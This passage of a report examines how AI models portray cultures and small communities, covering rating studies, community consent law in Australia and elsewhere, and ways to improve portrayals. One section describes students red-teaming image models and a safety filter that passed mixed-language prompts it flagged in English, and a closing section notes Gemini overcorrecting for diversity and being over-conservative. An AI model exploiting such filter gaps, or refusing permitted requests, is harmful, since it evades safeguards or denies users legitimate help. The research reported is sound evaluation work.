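For every object except the cane, GPT-4o did no better than a judge that always said no, despite agreement of 78 to 88 per cent. The researcher had rejected about three-quarters of the braille notetakers that GPT-4o approved, and all of the boats it approved. So a developer who used GPT-4o to select pictures would end up with many wrong ones.

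GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98 per cent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 per cent of the time on whether braille dots formed valid characters. It did worst on shapes, arrangements and materials, which are often what people from the community care about most. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models may recognise these details more accurately, but a developer would have to check that for each object.

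The rubrics are also simpler than the discussions behind them. Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, and Johnson and colleagues left out any highly contested criterion, such as red tape on a cane. In Britain, red bands on a white cane show that the user is deaf as well as blind. The rubric therefore omits a feature that may matter a great deal to a small group within the community.

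### Students who looked for failures

For *Going PLACES*, a team led by Google DeepMind recruited students at universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab to red-team image models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail. Each prompt produced 12 pictures from a mix of models. More than 500 students submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a picture that they considered harmful, with notes on the kind of harm. University staff checked the submissions.

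The results include mistakes that few outsiders would think to look for. One student asked for a picture of an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a Ghanaian people, but the picture showed a white man operating on a sheep. In another picture, the Hindu goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional stringed instrument. Students also reported breaches of local norms that standard safety categories don't cover, such as a man in Ghana waving with his left hand, which people there consider rude.

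In many of the other cases, the student had asked for the offensive scene. One prompt requested Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which is taboo in Ghana, and another requested Muslims gambling in Mecca. A model that draws such a scene is following instructions, and a newspaper might need that picture for a story about people who break the taboo. The left-hand wave is a better example of a model's own failure because the prompt mentioned only "an African man waving". The researchers do not settle what a model should do when a request conflicts with local norms.

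The collection consists only of failures, so it can't show how often models fail. Its subjects also reflect the researchers' weekly feedback, which encouraged students to draw on local life. Even so, only 58 per cent of the prompts contained a culture-specific term, compared with 74 per cent in an earlier online challenge open to anyone. The students' references covered a wider range of subjects, such as food, ritual and law, while those in the earlier challenge focused heavily on art.

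According to *Going PLACES*, existing image-safety classifiers didn't match the students' submissions. Filters that check prompts were also inconsistent when students mixed languages. One prompt about serving raw pork passed as safe when it included the word "masjid", but not when the researchers translated that as "mosque". ShieldGemma, a Google filter, passed about 39 per cent of the mixed-language prompts whose English translations it flagged. This comparison doesn't show whether the filter's judgments match the students'.

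Anyone can run the students' prompts on a new model, but the students' judgements apply only to the old pictures, so people from the four regions would have to judge the new ones.

### Automatic scores and human ratings

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of programs with people. Four image models illustrated 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries. Three people from the relevant country rated each of the 3,637 pictures, considering both what the prompt stated and what it implied. For example, a prompt about a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding implies a priest and a sacred fire.

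In 44 per cent of ratings, people gave less than full marks for how well the picture matched the prompt. Of these ratings, 68 per cent involved something the prompt stated and 49 per cent something it implied, with some involving both. Models therefore missed plain instructions in about 30 per cent of all ratings and unstated customs in about 22 per cent.

The best automatic score had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between different people's ratings. For the overall rating, the two correlations were 0.31 and 0.42. Automatic scores agreed less with people's ratings of image quality.

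The programs differed from people more in their reasons than in their scores. One of the best programs, VIEScore, explains its ratings in words, and Nayak and colleagues had four language models judge how well these explanations covered the problems people had raised. The explanations averaged 2.19 out of 5, and only 2.37 when VIEScore was given the instructions written for human raters. A program like this might mark down a wedding picture for its lighting when people had marked it down for the missing fire. The scores would agree, but a developer who followed the program's explanation would fix the lighting instead of adding the fire.

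Raters in this study found stereotypes in only 10 to 16 per cent of pictures, depending on the model, compared with nearly 75 per cent in *Back to the Communities*. The studies used different models and prompts, and they also showed people different sets of pictures. The small groups in *Back to the Communities* looked at 39 pictures of their own country and could notice that the same clothes kept coming back. Nayak and colleagues generated one picture per model for each prompt and acknowledge that this makes stereotypes harder to identify. A single picture of a Mexican man in a sombrero, for example, doesn't show whether the model usually depicts Mexicans that way. A stereotype rate therefore means little unless the study also reports how many pictures each person saw and what the researchers asked.

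### Which insiders should judge

Nayak and colleagues required raters to be nationals who were born in the country, spent most of their childhood there and, for every country except China, still lived there. These rules exclude people who know a place only from their parents' stories, but they would also exclude the Irish emigrants who knew best how people abroad use the Guinness stereotype.

Where someone lives affects which questions they can answer. A participant from Punjab in the South Asian workshops said village women there no longer cover their heads, which someone who left 30 years ago might not know. But an emigrant may be a better judge of what a foreign employer will conclude from a picture. City people can also be unfamiliar with much of their own country. At the Pakistani workshop, someone from Skardu, in the mountainous north, described ten days of celebrations and egg-breaking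 contests for the spring festival of Nauroz, and another participant said she had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. The students who worked on *Going PLACES* were younger, better educated and probably more familiar with Western media than most people in their regions, so they may have missed things a farmer would have noticed.

National panels are especially unsuitable for judging pictures of small peoples. About 5 per cent of Canadians are Indigenous, so a study that chose three Canadian raters at random would have a 14 per cent chance of including at least one Indigenous rater and less than a 1 per cent chance of including two or more. Even a panel drawn from a single Indigenous people could have the same problem if only a few members knew the subject of the picture.

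Sun and colleagues had one "qualified annotator" for each border people score the answers, with the reference card to consult. The card helps because someone who grew up Hani in China may know little about the Akha in Thailand. But nobody knows whether a second annotator would have given the same scores.

A majority vote can hide the most informative judgement. In the Nigerian group, the two men saw nothing demeaning in one picture of "a person in Nigeria". The only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning. A majority vote would record the picture as harmless. It would be more useful to report who was on each side and then ask other women in Nigeria. A group of three is too small to show whether her view came from her sex, where she lived or her own taste.

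Discussion can help when people disagree because they know different things, as with Nauroz. It can also pressure someone who holds a minority view, so it makes sense to collect individual ratings first, as in the South Asian workshops.

### Who does the checking

A reliable test needs about as many judgements for a people of 900 as for one of 60 million. If a test uses 300 pictures, three members judge each one, and each judgement takes two minutes, the work takes 30 hours. Testing ten new models a year would take 300 hours. If only five villagers in Ilvara knew the old customs well enough, each would spend 60 hours a year judging other people's products.

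This would not cost a developer much. At $15 an hour, the top of the range that Nayak and colleagues paid, Ilvara's 300 hours would cost $4,500 a year. Doing the same for 5,000 communities would cost $22.5 million a year, which is far more than a university team could afford but within reach of the largest AI companies. Finding the right people, translating and arranging the sessions would cost extra.

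Pay in the existing studies varied widely. Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, or less than £5, a bigger gap than the difference in prices between the two countries. Johnson and colleagues also warn that participants may never see better pictures in return for their work. Rubrics can reduce the labour because community members don't have to judge every new picture, but someone still has to check that the automatic judge can apply them.

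The work can also be distressing. *Going PLACES* provided a counsellor for the students in Punjab, and about 39 per cent used the service. Their red-teaming also exposed them to violent and sexual pictures, so judging ordinary pictures of village life would probably be less distressing. Still, people who check portrayals of their own community may spend hours looking at insulting ones.

Members of small communities already do some of this checking without pay whenever they try to get a usable picture of themselves. In *Back to the Communities*, participants from minorities needed more attempts than others did. One man from Myanmar who wanted pictures of Rohingya culture said he had tried almost every AI platform, but the faces and objects were still wrong.

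## What community consent can cover

Community consent is agreement that a community gives or withholds by its own procedures. Many Indigenous organisations want it to give them an earlier say, because a photo library may already be selling a picture by the time community members judge it. A dancer who consents to a photograph of herself doesn't consent on behalf of her people. Most consent rules grew out of disputes over land, museum collections and research, so it isn't obvious how they apply to a program that describes people to strangers.

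### Declarations, labels and protocols

Most of the later rules build on the *Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples*, which the United Nations (2007) adopted as a resolution. It isn't a treaty, so it isn't legally binding by itself. Five of its articles, on forced relocation, cultural property, new laws, land and hazardous materials, use the phrase "free, prior and informed consent". "Free" usually means without pressure, "prior" before the activity starts, and "informed" with knowledge of what the other side plans to do.

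Article 11 requires states to provide redress for "cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property" taken without this consent or in breach of a people's own laws. Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage, including their designs, stories and knowledge, and their intellectual property in it. It doesn't mention consent, but a right to control something normally includes a right to refuse.

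Descriptions of a people come under Articles 15 and 16, which are much weaker and don't require a travel writer to ask for consent. Education and public information should "appropriately" reflect the dignity and diversity of Indigenous cultures. States must ensure that their own media reflect this diversity, but they need only encourage private media to do so, "without prejudice to ensuring full freedom of expression".

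An Indigenous people could therefore cite Articles 11 and 31 against a company that prints its sacred design on a T-shirt. The villagers could cite only the wording about appropriate reflection against the second Ilvara text, and only if they are an Indigenous people. The United Nations' 1992 declaration on minorities contains no comparable right of consent, so a religious minority or a diaspora has even less to rely on.

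The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, apply similar ideas to data. The alliance wrote them partly in response to the open-data movement, which focuses more on making data easy to find and reuse than on who benefits. The principles cover data about Indigenous peoples as well as data that comes from them, and on that reading even a tourist's blog post about an Indigenous village is Indigenous data.

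Communities can use Traditional Knowledge Labels in digital archives and museum catalogues to tell users how to treat their material. The organisation Local Contexts supplies a set of labels, and each community adapts the wording. A community might use a label to ask for credit, to ask users to avoid commercial use, or to explain that only women should hear a song. The labels don't physically or legally prevent anyone from copying a recording, and a copy made by a program that takes the sound file without its catalogue entry does not include the label.

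Australian protocols for Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) set out whom artists and writers should consult. ICIP is the Australian term for Indigenous peoples' claims over their heritage, knowledge, stories and designs. The best-known protocols come from the national arts funding body, now called Creative Australia. They cover consent, interpretation, secrecy, attribution and the sharing of benefits, and artists who accept the body's grants must follow them. *Writing and Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property in an AI World* (Gul, 2026), written for the Australian Society of Authors, describes considering such protocols as an important part of the writing process. Ignoring them carries little legal risk unless a grant or contract requires a writer to follow them.

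The Larrakia Declaration sets out principles for Indigenous tourism. According to AdventureTravelNews' *The Larrakia Declaration on the Development of Indigenous Tourism* (2012), 191 delegates from 16 countries agreed on it in Darwin, on Larrakia land. Its preamble, reproduced in Travel Biz News' *The Larrakia Declaration on Indigenous Tourism* (2012), names the UN Declaration as its foundation. The first principle, as worded in QTIC's *Larrakia Principles*, is that respect for customary law, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions "will underpin all tourism decisions". Other principles let Indigenous peoples decide how far they take part in tourism and commit the industry to respecting their intellectual property.

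The UN's tourism agency (UNWTO) used the declaration as a basis for its *Recommendations on sustainable development of indigenous tourism* (2019). A travel company that endorses these principles would have trouble defending a brochure with invented body markings. But the delegates wrote the declaration ten years before ChatGPT, with tour operators and governments in mind. The company behind a chatbot that recommends a village may have no business relationship with anyone there.

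### Four points at which someone could ask

A model's portrayal of a community depends on four steps, usually carried out by different people. The table lists who could ask for consent at each step and how much a refusal would achieve.

| Step | Who could ask | Who could answer | What a refusal would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting material | Photographers, archives and compilers of training data | The people recorded, and the custodians of the song, design or story | The recording, or its release | Use of copies already in circulation |
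| Training a model | The developer | The community, for material it controls | Use of that material in the next model | Training on what outsiders have written |
| Generating a portrayal | The developer, once for a whole class of requests | The community's representatives | Certain outputs from that company's products | The same requests to other models |
| Publishing it | A publisher, photo library or travel company | The community's representatives, and anyone whose likeness or work appears | That publication | Other publications and private chats |

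Asking for consent is simplest when one person collects the material. Someone who wants to record Ilvara's festival songs can ask the singers, but a web crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, collects material without contacting them. Asking is harder with old recordings because the legal owner is often the collector or an archive. An archive could lawfully hand over a song that the singers' grandchildren would rather keep private. According to IF Magazine, the Australian Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI found that AI tools were harvesting culturally sensitive material without consent.

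To honor a refusal during training, the developer has to know which of billions of documents it covers, and the labels that could help are often missing. After training, an engineer can't simply delete a song, because it isn't stored in any single place in the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to train the model again without it. Developers rarely do that for one village, so a late objection mostly affects the next model.

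A developer couldn't ask Ilvara's council about every prompt that mentions the village, but it could ask once and set a standing rule, for example that its products won't write new verses for the ritual songs. The developer couldn't enforce such a rule on a model that people can download and run on their own computers. Too broad a rule could also do damage. If the chatbot refused to describe Ilvara at all, a curious reader would probably turn to the brochures.

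Publication is the only step at which someone can show the community the actual portrayal and wait for an answer. A magazine editor could send the council both Ilvara texts before choosing one, and Adobe could have consulted the relevant peoples before it listed the pictures with made-up markings. In a chat, the traveller sees the answer as the model generates it, so nobody can first ask the community to consent to that particular portrayal. Chat answers are also the kind of portrayal that is hardest to correct afterwards.

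### Why permission for data doesn't settle the portrayal

Suppose Ilvara's council lets a developer train a model on 500 recordings so it can learn the village language. Two years later, a hotel uses the model to write a brochure much like the second Ilvara text. The council gave free and prior consent to the use of the recordings, but it couldn't have given informed consent to the brochure, because nobody knew then that the brochure would exist or what it would say.

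A contract could forbid some later uses, such as tourism marketing. To enforce it, the council would have to discover the breach and show that the developer was responsible. That could be difficult, because a brochure written in English might not contain any words from the recordings, and the model could have learned about the thatch from a travel blog.

A refusal has the opposite weakness, because a model can portray a people entirely from outsiders' writing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 passages about Ilvara, 200 by villagers and 800 by visitors. Thatched roofs appear in 10 per cent of the villagers' passages and 60 per cent of the visitors'. The share of all passages that mention thatch is

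(200 × 0.10 + 800 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.50.

If the villagers withdraw their writing, only the visitors' passages remain and the share rises to 60 per cent, so their refusal makes the training text about them more exotic. These numbers are invented, and the real effect would depend on how much a community publishes and how the developer weights it. Still, a community that wants a better portrayal may have a reason to contribute if it trusts the developer.

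Refusing can still be the right choice when the aim is to protect the material. Ilvara could withhold its ritual songs and address how it is portrayed by publishing a plain account of its school, buses and fishing cooperative.

### ICIP in Australian law

Australia has some of the most developed protocols for Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), but ICIP is not a general legal right there. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) credits this legal point to IP Australia, the government's intellectual property office. In its consultation paper *Stand-alone legislation for Indigenous Knowledge* (2022), the office acknowledged that the existing legal framework wasn't designed to give First Nations people full protection.

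Copyright does not protect community designs well because it normally belongs to an identifiable author, expires, and covers a particular work but not a style or idea. An ancient design may have no known author, and a community may regard it as a continuing responsibility. In a 1998 case about a painting by John Bulun Bulun, the Federal Court of Australia recognised that the artist had a duty to protect his people's ritual knowledge, but did not accept that the Ganalbingu people owned the copyright with him.

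Other laws cover parts of the problem. *Indigenous Knowledge and Design* lists consumer law, heritage law, native title and passing off (a legal claim against sellers who misrepresent their goods as someone else's). Consumer law can be effective against fakes. In 2019 the Federal Court fined a souvenir wholesaler, Birubi Art, A$2.3 million for presenting Indonesian-made goods as the work of Aboriginal people. A seller who sold AI-generated designs as Aboriginal art might face a similar case, but one who described Aboriginal life as "timeless" almost certainly wouldn't.

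The government has promised a separate law. An earlier study for the government, summarised in Arts Law's *Standing Together for Stand-Alone Legislation*, made seven recommendations, the first of which was a new intellectual property right in traditional knowledge and cultural expressions. The Law Council of Australia's *Submission on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property rights* (2024) recommended basing the law on the UN Declaration and two human rights treaties. According to the Office for the Arts' *Protecting Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property*, the government has provided A$13.4 million over four years, set up an Indigenous expert group and held community meetings from March to June 2024. As of mid-2026, it was still "exploring legislative options".

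Even a strong version of this law might not cover most portrayals in the studies of chatbots and image generators. The Office for the Arts defines cultural expressions as things like music, designs, names, ceremonies and narratives. The law would presumably cover copying a people's ceremonial design, but probably not writing in one's own words that they live in huts, since both the wording and the mistake are the writer's.

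### Payment or permission

Australia's current debate about AI training is mainly about copyright. In October 2025 the government ruled out an exception that would have let companies mine text and data without permission. It repeated this position in its response to the Senate inquiry, quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026). In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian works "without the artist's control".

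By November, creators' groups feared that he was retreating. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents copyright industries and workers, wrote to him to oppose several options it understood the government was considering. One was statutory licensing, which lets a company use a work without asking as long as it pays a set fee. Another was extended collective licensing, which lets an organisation that sells licences for its members also sell them for creators who never joined, usually with a chance to opt out. An artist who wants money might accept either, but someone who wants to keep a sacred design out of a model altogether could not refuse under a pure statutory licence, and under extended collective licensing would have to know about the opt-out.

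The Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. In Recommendation 31, the committee asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, and calls for strong penalties (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators' work*). Related recommendations concern openness about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses. *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* (Dynamic Business) notes that none of the report's more than 40 recommendations is law yet. The government expects draft legislation in early 2027.

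Bansal points out that a payment scheme assumes training may go ahead if companies pay. Four days before the report, the law firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a possible class action on the opposite premise, that training should not have happened without consent. The report doesn't explain how payment would work. The scheme's value to artists would also depend on whether the eventual law covers image generators and models that companies train abroad.

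A larger problem for communities is who would get the money. A travel writer who describes Ilvara owns the copyright in her article, so a scheme that pays rights holders would pay her and give nothing to the villagers she describes. The scheme would also pay nobody for a design too old for copyright, unless Parliament created a communal right. Okely's comment on AI images, like the protocols, concerns permission from the people to whom the markings belong, and a copyright payment can't provide that permission.

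### New Zealand, Canada and the World Intellectual Property Organization

New Zealand's Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014 covers a single composition, the haka that the national rugby team made famous. It requires commercial publications, among others, to credit the chief Te Rauparaha and his people, Ngāti Toa, but doesn't let Ngāti Toa forbid the use. In 2011 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, had recommended broader protection, including a commission to handle complaints about offensive uses of Māori works. AI has made the issue pressing again. *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026), a Māori radio report, describes alarm among artists and legal experts over the use of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music.

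Canada passed a law in 2021 that commits the federal government to making its laws consistent with the UN Declaration. Australia has no equivalent, although a parliamentary committee recommended similar consistency in a report announced by the House of Representatives (2023). Canada's recent steps on AI and culture are mostly advisory. Nichols (2026) reports in *Feds establish AI advisory council for culture* that a 14-member council will advise government and industry. One speaker at an earlier national meeting argued that Indigenous communities must keep their say in how people develop and use AI, as summarised in the Government of Canada's *What We Heard at The National Summit on Artificial Intelligence and Culture*. A House of Commons committee has called for clear labels on AI content, according to Narcity's *AI content should be labelled* (2026), but a label wouldn't give communities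 a right to refuse.

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, concluded a treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge in May 2024. The treaty is about patents and requires some applicants to disclose which Indigenous people supplied the knowledge behind an invention based on a plant or other genetic resource. It does not require a company to disclose anything when it generates pictures of those people. Practice Source's *2024 Francis Gurry Lecture in Intellectual Property* (2024) raises the question of whether the treaty will also shape future protection for cultural expressions.

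### What Indigenous artists and writers ask for

Indigenous artists and writers have different complaints about AI. Sally Scales, a Pitjantjatjara artist who chairs an advisory group at the National Gallery of Australia, said in November 2026 that images drawing on First Nations art can weaken artists' control over their work and its meaning. EconoTimes, which relayed her comments from the Guardian, also reported that the Guardian had searched Temu, Shein and Amazon and found products with Aboriginal-style designs, mostly without an artist's name. The Guardian didn't establish that AI had made any of them.

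In Canada, the Anishinaabe columnist Niigaan Sinclair (2026) makes the broader claim in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* that AI is "basically theft". He defines theft as using another person's ideas and creations without their consent. Copyright law doesn't protect ideas, so paying for copied works wouldn't fully answer his complaint.

Koyah Morgan-Banke, a 20-year-old from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations, makes designs in an Indigenous style called formline and works as a fashion model. In *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, she told O'Malley (2026) that AI excites her in science but is "horrifying" in creative work. She now competes with computer-generated models for jobs. A right over her people's designs could help her as an artist, but it wouldn't stop a fashion company from using a computer-generated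 model instead of her.

The most detailed Australian requests come from organisations. IP Australia's *Empowering Indigenous Knowledge and advancing IP systems* reports that First Nations people have asked for control, protection, recognition and respect. The National Association for the Visual Arts wants opt-in consent, attribution and licensing. In its July 2025 survey of more than 890 artists, 73 per cent supported compensation for AI training and over 80 per cent saw risks to their income, practice and moral rights. The artists weren't all Indigenous, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. Support for compensation also doesn't indicate how many artists would refuse to let their work be used however much they were paid.

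APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had sought a licence in Australia in four years. The organisation would profit from such licences, but a developer could easily disprove its claim by producing one request.

Most of these demands concern someone's work, income or likeness. They support requiring consent for collection and training, and sometimes for publication. They give much weaker support to a rule that outsiders need permission to describe a people, and this report has no record of any of these artists asking for one.

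### Objections to community consent

Communities disagree, and many have no single spokesperson. If one member approves a brochure and another objects, a publisher can't satisfy both. Under Article 18 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to take part in decisions that affect their rights through "representatives chosen by themselves in accordance with their own procedures". This excludes a spokesperson chosen by the publisher. The approach works fairly well where a people has a council that its members accept, but it is less convincing where two bodies claim authority or the council seldom listens to women or younger people.

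Agreement is even harder when several peoples share the same heritage. Three peoples hold Wandjina figures sacred. If each would agree to 80 per cent of requests, and they decided independently, all three would agree to only about 51 per cent (0.8³). A company might consider that an unreasonable obstacle, but the custodians might think it right that one people can't sell what belongs to all three. This difficulty is a good reason to require community consent only for things that a community holds in common, and to leave members free to license their own portraits and stories.

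A right to refuse could also protect powerful people from criticism. Suppose a reporter finds that the managers of Ilvara's cooperative are cheating the fishers. If she needed the council's consent to write about the village, and the managers sat on the council, they could stop the story, and a rule meant to protect the fishers would harm them. Supporters of consent can propose exempting journalism, criticism and research, as New Zealand's Ka Mate law does for its much lighter duty to give credit. The exemption would also have to cover community members who criticise their own leaders. A general veto over portrayals would be indefensible without this exemption, though the exemption would be hard to define for AI because the same chatbot answer could serve a reporter or a hotel.

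An equally serious objection is that people should be free to use facts. Nobody owns the fact that Ilvara has 900 inhabitants, and requiring permission to repeat it would severely hamper encyclopaedias and leave outsiders more ignorant. The CARE principles face this objection if authority over data "about" a people means authority over every true statement about them. They avoid most of it if they are read more narrowly, as guidance for researchers and institutions that hold datasets.

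Some knowledge, though, is secret. In 1976, Pitjantjatjara men persuaded a court in the Northern Territory to halt sales there of a book in which the anthropologist Charles Mountford revealed ceremonies that men had explained to him in confidence decades earlier. The court relied on the ordinary law of confidence, which also protects business secrets, so respecting this kind of refusal doesn't require giving anyone ownership of facts in general. That law is harder to apply to a model that learned the secret from a copy of the book, since the developer may never have known it was secret.

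Peoples in voluntary isolation can't be asked for consent, and trying to ask could kill them by bringing in diseases to which they have no immunity. Marketplace's *When isolated Indigenous communities become content* (2026) describes an American influencer who travelled illegally to North Sentinel Island, off India, and left a Diet Coke for its inhabitants. Advocates regard such visits as a growing threat, although confirmed cases are rare. Treating the absence of consent as a refusal is a clear and sensible rule for filming and collecting other material on site.

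The same rule makes less sense for writing. The islanders have shown that they don't want visitors, but they have expressed no view on an encyclopaedia article that explains why people should stay away. Banning every description could remove warnings that help protect them. A generated picture of their daily life wouldn't help protect them, and the model would have to invent most of it because outsiders know so little about how they live.

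## What makes the portrayals better

Even when a community agrees to a portrayal, the model may show its members in feathers instead of the caps they expected. Improving the result requires changing the model's input, changing the model itself, or checking its output. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly with national cultures and older models, and the gains are clearer for objects and facts than for framing.

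### More specific prompts

A specific prompt often helps by replacing some of the model's guesses with instructions, though models sometimes ignore them. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked seven models questions such as which of two names is common locally. Adding "I live in Turkey" to an English question usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over asking in Turkish without naming the country.

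In open-ended writing, stories became more stereotyped when the prompt named the country, although an AI model judged this, not people from those countries. The researchers also collected 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and measured how alike they were. Naming the country raised the similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's small models. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be noise.

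Veselovsky and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing the numbers a model computes as it writes. They averaged these numbers over prompts with the cultural context and over prompts without it, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a "steering vector". Adding a multiple of this vector pushes the model towards the local culture without mentioning the country. The steered stories were as varied as those from plain prompts and less stereotyped. But a travel writer using a commercial chatbot can't change these numbers, and the method hasn't been tested on a small people with little text online.

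The kind of detail added to a prompt affects how well generated pictures represent a culture. *Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look up objects such as the *hangari*, a Korean storage jar, and rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 2. Sixty-six people familiar with the eight countries involved ranked four pictures at a time, with 1 as the best. For cultural representation, the average rank was 2.73 for plain prompts, 2.56 for prompts that added an object's background and purpose, and 2.18 for prompts that also described its appearance. Pictures from the fullest prompts beat those from plain prompts 61 per cent of the time.

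Extra detail can also make a picture worse. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) reports that detailed prompts written by GPT-4 sometimes included invented features, and that simpler prompts tended to produce more accurate pictures. When Johnson and colleagues asked DALL-E for a pallanguzhi board, the rewritten prompt specified an atmosphere of "nostalgia and serenity". The useful details are visible facts the writer has checked, such as metal roofs in Ilvara. Words such as "ancient" mostly lead the model to make up a costume.

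### Sources at the time of writing

A developer can also attach a search engine or a collection of documents, so that the model receives relevant passages with the prompt. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) tested both with a small Gemini model. Web search raised the model's score on everyday questions about Ethiopia from 60.3 to 74.2 per cent. A purpose-built collection raised it only to 62.9 per cent, partly because the collection lacked many of the facts. About a fifth of the entries in one of the collection's four sources, and about a quarter in another, concerned the United States.

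Web search also brought in stereotypes. One test described a person as "a fighter", for example, and asked for the person's nationality. The only right answer was "unsure", and the model picked the stereotyped nationality considerably more often when it could search the web.

When ninety people, nine from each of ten countries, rated stories set in their own country, giving the model facts from either kind of source made no significant difference to the ratings. The comparison slightly disadvantages search, because the model sometimes summarised its search results instead of writing the story the prompt asked for. Still, the result is consistent with the gap between the knowledge models contain and what they write.

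The researchers didn't test accounts that communities had written about themselves for this purpose. Such accounts should at least reduce the dependence on travel blogs. They wouldn't solve the framing problem, though, even with the common instruction to use only the information provided, which the second Ilvara text nearly meets. A writer would also have to specify which facts must appear.

### Training on pictures that members choose

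Further training changes the model's defaults, so it can help people who never write a careful prompt. For *SCoFT* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2024), people who had lived in China, Korea, India, Mexico or Nigeria for at least five years collected 150 to 200 pictures per country, covering both modern and traditional life, and wrote the captions by hand. This addresses the skewed photographs and captions that probably lead models to add costumes where they don't belong.

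The team then trained Stable Diffusion to move towards these pictures and away from its own earlier attempts at the same scenes. A simplified version of the error they reduced is

error = max(*d*₊ − *d*₋ + *m*, 0),

where *d*₊ is the new picture's distance from the collected photograph, *d*₋ is its distance from the old model's version, and *m* is a safety margin. With a margin of 0.2, a picture at distances 0.5 and 0.4 has an error of 0.3. Once training has moved it to 0.3 and 0.6, the error is zero.

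In 766 comparisons, 51 people from the five countries found the retrained model's pictures more culturally relevant and less stereotyped than the original model's. A village of 900 could collect 200 pictures, so small communities could use the method, but nobody in this study tried it with one. The collectors were also allowed to use pictures from Google searches, which may include some of the outsider's view.

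A model trained on a small collection may also reproduce the training pictures almost exactly, so the team added a penalty to discourage this. For a community, a near-copy of a family photograph or a restricted design could be worse than a vague stereotype.

### From Midjourney to a custom generator

The Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity project (AIAI) let Indigenous people test a commercial image generator and then help design one of their own. *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* (Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy, 2025) describes online sessions in 2023 with 18 participants from Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Peru. (N8 CIR's interview with the project's leader, *Thea Pitman*, gives 17.) The participants, who included artists, writers and community leaders, wrote prompts with the researchers and discussed the pictures that Midjourney 5 and 5.1 produced.

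The project titled its preliminary findings *‘These Aren’t My Relatives!’*. Some prompts consisted only of a people's name, such as "Tikuna" or "Kaingang", but the pictures were still often stereotyped and gave little accurate detail about particular peoples. Other prompts made a clichéd picture likely, for example by combining "Indigenous" with "mud hut" and "survival", so those pictures are weaker evidence against the model.

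The participants disliked the pictures but were enthusiastic about making them, because they felt more in control of how they appeared. Unlike the subject of a tourist's photograph, someone who writes the prompt can reject a picture and try again. That control was limited, since Midjourney still chose the training data and the filters. The project sought people who were curious about the tools, so their enthusiasm may not be typical of their communities.

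In early 2024 the team began designing a generator based on Stable Diffusion. Participants can train their own versions on textile patterns, facial features or clothing. It runs offline, so nobody has to upload a design to a company's servers. Rauh and colleagues present this as a way to keep control of the data.

Less is known about how good the custom versions' pictures are. *AIAI*, a summary of the project, reports that early results have been exhibited in Leeds, Santiago and Dublin. This suggests the artists made some pictures worth showing, but exhibitions display selected work. Rauh and colleagues give no ratings or error rates. Members of each people could rate unlabelled pictures from the custom versions, plain Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. They should judge faces and settings as well as textiles, because a version trained on a weaver's patterns might put a correct pattern on a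 stereotyped person.

Ownership of the trained versions is also unsettled. Rauh and colleagues discuss individual and group stewardship and authorship, but don't name a legal owner. Sharing data on a remote machine was awkward because ordinary computer accounts are built for one person. Participants also had slow connections and small, often broken phone screens. The tool was still in development in 2025, and one chapter of the project's book, *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* (University of London Press, 2026), calls it a prototype. So far it is for artists who want to portray themselves, and it doesn't change what a tourist gets when asking a commercial chatbot for a picture of the Kaingang.

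### Automatic diversity rules

Developers can instruct a model to vary the race or gender of the people it draws, but such a rule can go wrong. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew Nazis from the Second World War as racially diverse, according to Android Authority's *Google pauses AI image generation of people after Gemini creates questionable content* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature.

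In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) admitted on Google's behalf that some pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". He said the model had overcompensated in some cases and been over-conservative in others (Businessworld, 2024). Varying people's race makes sense when a user asks for "a doctor" without specifying race, but not when the user asks for a historical group whose members are known.

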